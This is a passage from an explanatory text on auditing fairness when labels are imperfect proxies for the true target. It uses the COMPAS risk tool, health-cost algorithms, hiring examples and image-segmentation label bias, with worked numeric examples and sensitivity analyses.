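However, calibration removes only part of the effect of how common an outcome is. Suppose a useless model gave every student the same score. After calibration, the score would imply a 93% chance that each student was White, and the model's average log loss would be 0.25 for race and 0.69 for above-median grades. The model would therefore seem to predict race best. A useless model could also pass a test it should fail, for instance if 95% of people had the acceptable outcome and half had the impermissible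 one.

An auditor can guard against this by adding a measure that doesn't depend on how common the outcome is. On such a measure, where guessing scores 0.5, the ordinary admissions model scored 0.89 for race, between 0.63 and 0.76 for the acceptable proxies, and 0.50 for gender, so both of its results look sound. The failure of the model trained to hide race is less convincing, because its scores correlated less with race (0.10) than with any of the acceptable proxies (0.14 to 0.21).

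A failed test is inconclusive, because a sound model can fail if the sample is too small. The procedure limits only the chance of passing a model that doesn't meet the definition. After a failure, Coston advises collecting more data first, and then reconsidering what the model should predict. Adjusting the model until it passes would make it more likely that an unsound model passes, so the auditor should list in advance every model to be tested and set a stricter standard when there are several.

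Coston also applied the test to COMPAS, the criminal risk tool, with rearrest within two years as the acceptable proxy. The impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS failed clearly for age and narrowly for race, with a p-value for race of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Neither result shows that COMPAS predicts age or race instead of rearrest. Fewer defendants were under 25 than were rearrested, so the problem with unequal frequencies arises here too.

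Coston stresses that a clear pass would not have vindicated COMPAS either, because arrests may be a poor measure of crime. The test can't detect an error that the model shares with the acceptable proxy. To catch the health algorithm's fault, an auditor would have had to name cost as the impermissible outcome and find a better measure of need to compare it with.

### How much hidden crime would reverse a finding

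Another approach, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis, is to ask how wrong the label would have to be to overturn a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies it to the problem of people who reoffend without being caught.

Suppose police rearrest 50% of the White defendants with a certain score and 55% of the Black defendants with the same score. The score seems to overstate the risk that White defendants pose. But if police never arrest an innocent person, the true reoffending rate is the rearrest rate divided by the share of reoffenders whom police catch. The table assumes police catch 80% of Black reoffenders.

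| White reoffenders caught | White defendants who reoffend | Black defendants who reoffend | Whose risk the score overstates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62.5% | 68.8% | White defendants' |
| 72.7% | 68.8% | 68.8% | Neither |
| 65% | 76.9% | 68.8% | Black defendants' |

The finding reverses if White reoffenders are less than 91% (50/55) as likely to be caught as Black reoffenders. The auditor only needs to know whether the ratio of the two rates could plausibly be that low, not the rates themselves.

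An audit's finding can depend on a small number of undetected reoffenders. A risk tool that Fogliato and colleagues built from Pennsylvania court records seemed to overstate the risk of White offenders. This apparent error could disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 White offenders had reoffended without being arrested, assuming that the records for Black offenders were complete. Police would have missed only 6.9% of White reoffenders.

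By contrast, COMPAS appeared calibrated for rearrest across the two races. It would fail the same statistical test with as few as 20 hidden White reoffenders if they all had a score of 8. When the researchers limited the number hidden at each score to 10% of the recorded reoffenders, it took 30 hidden reoffenders to make COMPAS fail. These are worst cases, and the same number spread across all the scores would affect the test result less.

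Error rates also depend on which defendants reoffend without being rearrested. Suppose a model rates 350 of 1,000 White defendants as high risk. Police rearrest 400 of the 1,000, including 200 of those rated high risk. Judged by rearrests, the model misses 50% of reoffenders and wrongly flags 25% of the others. Now suppose another 100 defendants reoffended without being rearrested.

| Hidden reoffenders rated high risk | Reoffenders missed | False alarms among the rest |
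|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% |
| Half | 50% | 20% |
| All | 40% | 10% |

If the model misses 45% of Black reoffenders, an auditor who knows only that 100 White reoffenders are hidden can't tell which group the model misses more often.

This kind of analysis can still weaken the popular argument that COMPAS's error rates differ between Black and White defendants simply because the groups reoffend at different rates. That argument was a reply to the news organisation ProPublica, which reported in 2016 that COMPAS gave more false alarms for Black defendants and missed more White reoffenders. For the true reoffending rates to be equal, 12% of White defendants would have to be hidden reoffenders. Fogliato and colleagues found that, for most ways of distributing those people across the scores, the gaps in error rates would then be larger than the recorded ones.

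An auditor has to look outside the court records to decide how many hidden reoffenders are plausible. Fogliato and colleagues cite limited evidence that differences in policing are not a major cause of racial gaps in arrests for violent crime. The evidence of unequal policing is much stronger for drug offences. Surveys suggest that White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. A ratio of 91% is therefore easier to believe for drug offences than for violent ones.

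Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, turned this approach into a general tool. The auditor draws a diagram of what affects what, sets a limit on how often the label may be wrong, and adds any other assumptions. A program searches for the highest and lowest values of the fairness measure that fit both the data and the assumptions. The tool reproduced the earlier results for COMPAS, and the researchers could then vary the assumptions, for instance by supposing that all the errors came from false convictions rather than undetected crime.

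The assumption that being caught has nothing to do with a defendant's characteristics made a particularly large difference. If it holds, hidden reoffenders resemble those whom police catch. In the example, half of the hidden reoffenders would be rated high risk, so the true share of reoffenders the model misses would be exactly 50%. This removes the uncertainty, but only by assuming that police don't pay more attention to the kind of person the model rates as risky. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security. They recommend starting with as few as possible, then adding others one at a time to see which most affects the result.

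The researchers also examined 14 datasets that are popular in fairness research. Every dataset had at least one of three problems: a proxy label, people missing from the data, or outcomes that the organisation's other policies had affected. About 60% had all three. In a test on income data, allowing for 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people raised the worst-case gap in error rates to the highest possible value.

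Measures that rely heavily on the recorded outcome were the most fragile, especially those that measure how many of the people a model selects turn out to have that outcome. Equal selection rates were the most robust, but this is little reason to prefer them, because selection rates barely use the outcome and a model can have equal rates and still predict the wrong target.

### People whose ranking depends on the label

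An employer hiring sales staff could predict sales, customer ratings or how well an applicant works with others, and might have no good reason to prefer one. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, suggest finding out who is affected by the choice. The auditor trains a model on each plausible label, puts the predictions on a common scale, and ranks people by a weighted average:

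score(x) = w₁ŷ₁(x) + w₂ŷ₂(x) + … + wₖŷₖ(x)

Here ŷ₁ is the prediction of the first label, and the weights are at least zero and add up to 1. The method searches all possible weights for any that would change whether a person gets a place.

In this invented example, an employer has two jobs to fill. The predictions are in standard deviations above the average.

| Applicant | Predicted sales | Predicted customer ratings | Equal weights | Gets a job |
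|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Whatever the weights |
| Ben | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.90 | If sales count most |
| Cal | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.10 | If ratings count most |
| Dee | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.20 | If both count about equally |
| Eve | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.40 | Never |

For three of the five applicants, the outcome depends on the weights, a share that Watson-Daniels and colleagues call multi-target ambiguity. Dee would lose out under either label alone, so the auditor should also try mixtures to see that her outcome can change. Some public agencies already combine predictions this way. A tool for allocating housing to homeless people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, adds up a person's predicted chances of inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and at least four emergency room visits.

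The researchers applied the method to the artificial health data that Obermeyer's team had released. They found that considerably more people could gain or lose a place when the label changed than when they switched between almost equally accurate models of a single label. The method can also find the largest and smallest share of places that a group could get under any set of weights, which shows how much the choice of label can affect a disparity.

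Watson-Daniels and colleagues regard a decision as strongly justified if it stays the same whichever label the model predicts. That holds only if the labels don't share an error. If Eve is a parent who works quiet weekday shifts, she may have had few chances to make sales or collect good ratings, so both labels would underrate her. A lot of disagreement between labels is a good reason to reconsider the target, but agreement is weaker evidence that the ranking is right.

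A calibration check against a single proxy can sometimes partly settle whether a model is calibrated across groups for the target. According to Mhasawade and colleagues, what the check can show depends on whether the target causes the proxy or the proxy causes the target. For example, if illness causes hospital stays in the same way in every group, a model that is calibrated across groups for illness should also be calibrated for hospital stays. A model that fails the check on hospital stays therefore fails on illness too, but a model that passes may still be miscalibrated for illness, because noise in the proxy may hide a gap.

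The reasoning is reversed when the proxy causes the target, as high blood pressure causes strokes. If strokes depend on blood pressure in the same way in every group, a model that passes the audit for blood pressure also passes for strokes. In both cases the auditor has to assume that the link between proxy and target is the same across groups, which is often in doubt.

Sometimes there are several ways to handle a missing label. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have come to court. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares several methods that are defensible but impossible to verify, such as assuming that all detained defendants would have appeared, leaving them out of the data, or copying the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges released.

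The method used to fill in unknown labels can greatly change the prediction for an individual. In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025), nine methods gave average predictions for one legal case that ranged from 0.02 to 0.93. Ordinary accuracy tests may not help to choose between them. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of recovery after cardiac arrest, found that models trained on different labels could perform about equally well on patients whose outcome was known, yet disagree drastically about patients whose outcome was unknown.

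### Correcting for known error rates

If an auditor knows how often a yes-or-no label is wrong, it is possible to work backwards to the target. In the model that Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, use, α is the chance that the label is positive when the true outcome is negative, and β is the chance that it is negative when the true outcome is positive. For people with the same inputs,

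recorded rate = (1 − β) · true rate + α · (1 − true rate)

so

true rate = (recorded rate − α) / (1 − α − β)

If α is 10% and β is 30%, a recorded rate of 40% implies a true rate of 50%.

Auditors rarely know α and β, but they can estimate them from two "anchors", which are facts about the true outcome. One possible anchor is that a certain kind of patient never has a disease. If doctors have recorded it in 10% of these patients, α must be 10%. Another is that a certain kind of patient always has it. If doctors have recorded it in 70% of these patients, β is 30%. A third is the true rate in the whole population, perhaps from a survey.

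If the anchor is wrong, the correction will be wrong too. Suppose the auditor assumes that every patient in a group has the disease, but only 85% do. Doctors recorded the disease in 61% of the group, so the auditor sets β at 39% and corrects the recorded rate of 40% to 59%, when the true rate is 50%.

Guerdan and colleagues found the same problem in data from two experiments, a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon and a job-training programme. They treated the recorded outcomes as the truth and flipped some at known rates. When they gave their method the correct error rates, it estimated the effects of the insurance and the training about as well as a model trained on the unflipped outcomes. It did badly when they estimated the error rates by assuming that some people were certain to have the outcome. That assumption was false in the Oregon data, where the highest risk was about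 85%. They could discover this because they had the unflipped outcomes, which an auditor who cannot observe the target would not have.

Correcting with the same error rates for everyone improves the estimates but leaves the ranking unchanged. To correct mis-prioritisation between groups, the auditor needs separate error rates for each group. In the earlier example, hospital clerks missed more readmissions in one group, and the two patients scored 0.45 and 0.42. Dividing these scores by the share of readmissions recorded in each patient's group, 0.9 and 0.6, gives their true risks of 50% and 70%, so the second patient now ranks first.

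Error rates can also depend on earlier decisions. Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed high cost as a sign of medical need in the health algorithm's setting. It wrongly flagged 37% of all patients without that need, but 64% of such patients in the care programme. It missed 38% of all patients with the need, but only 13% of those in the programme. This may be because closer supervision made enrolled patients more expensive. Error rates measured in one group of patients may therefore not apply to another.

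### Finding wrong labels from the data alone

Some methods look for suspicious labels without outside information. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, did this for models that outline objects in images, such as skin lesions. If annotators draw the training outlines too small for one group, the model may learn to do the same.

The researchers split the images into five parts, trained a model on four and used it to outline the objects in the fifth, repeating this until every image had a prediction. They then flagged the pixels where the model's prediction was confident but differed from the human outline, and compared how often this happened in each group. The direction of the difference also indicates whether the human outlines are too large or too small. The method assumes that the model has learned mostly from correct labels,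 so that where its confident predictions differ from the human outlines, the human outlines are probably wrong.

In a test on 30,000 pictures of faces, researchers shrank some of the women's outlines and left the men's unchanged. The rate of suspected errors stayed at about 3% for men. For women, it rose from 3.1% with no altered outlines to 9.3% when a quarter were altered and 15.0% when half were. The method also correctly identified the altered outlines as too small.

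An ordinary fairness check did much worse. When the share of altered outlines rose from half to three-quarters, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the altered outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured against the original ones.

But the new method's signal weakened when all the women's outlines were too small. The model had learned the mistake as the normal way to outline women's faces, so it disagreed less with those outlines. This seriously limits the method's use for detecting proxy-target failure, where the error often affects a whole group. If every patient who lives far from a clinic has a lower bill than equally ill patients elsewhere, none of those bills will look unusual beside the others.

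A difference in suspected error rates between groups can have causes other than bad labels. In a set of skin images, the rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers altered anything. The gap could come from worse outlines on the images of darker skin or from those images being harder to outline. Parikh and colleagues therefore describe their results as signs of possible label bias that need an expert's assessment.

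### Why the records cannot supply the target

The earlier formula for a proxy, P = T + b(g) + e, shows why all these methods need outside judgement. Suppose everyone in group B has 0.5 more need than an auditor thinks, and the proxy understates their need by 0.5 more than the auditor thinks. Every recorded value would be the same as if the auditor were right, so no calculation from those records alone can tell the two situations apart, however much data there is.

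An auditor can still state a conclusion and the assumption it depends on. In the arrest example, the score overstates the risk of White defendants if White reoffenders are at least 91% as likely to be caught as Black reoffenders. Police officers, defence lawyers and researchers who survey people about their own offending may disagree about whether this condition holds, but they can see what they would have to show to change the conclusion.
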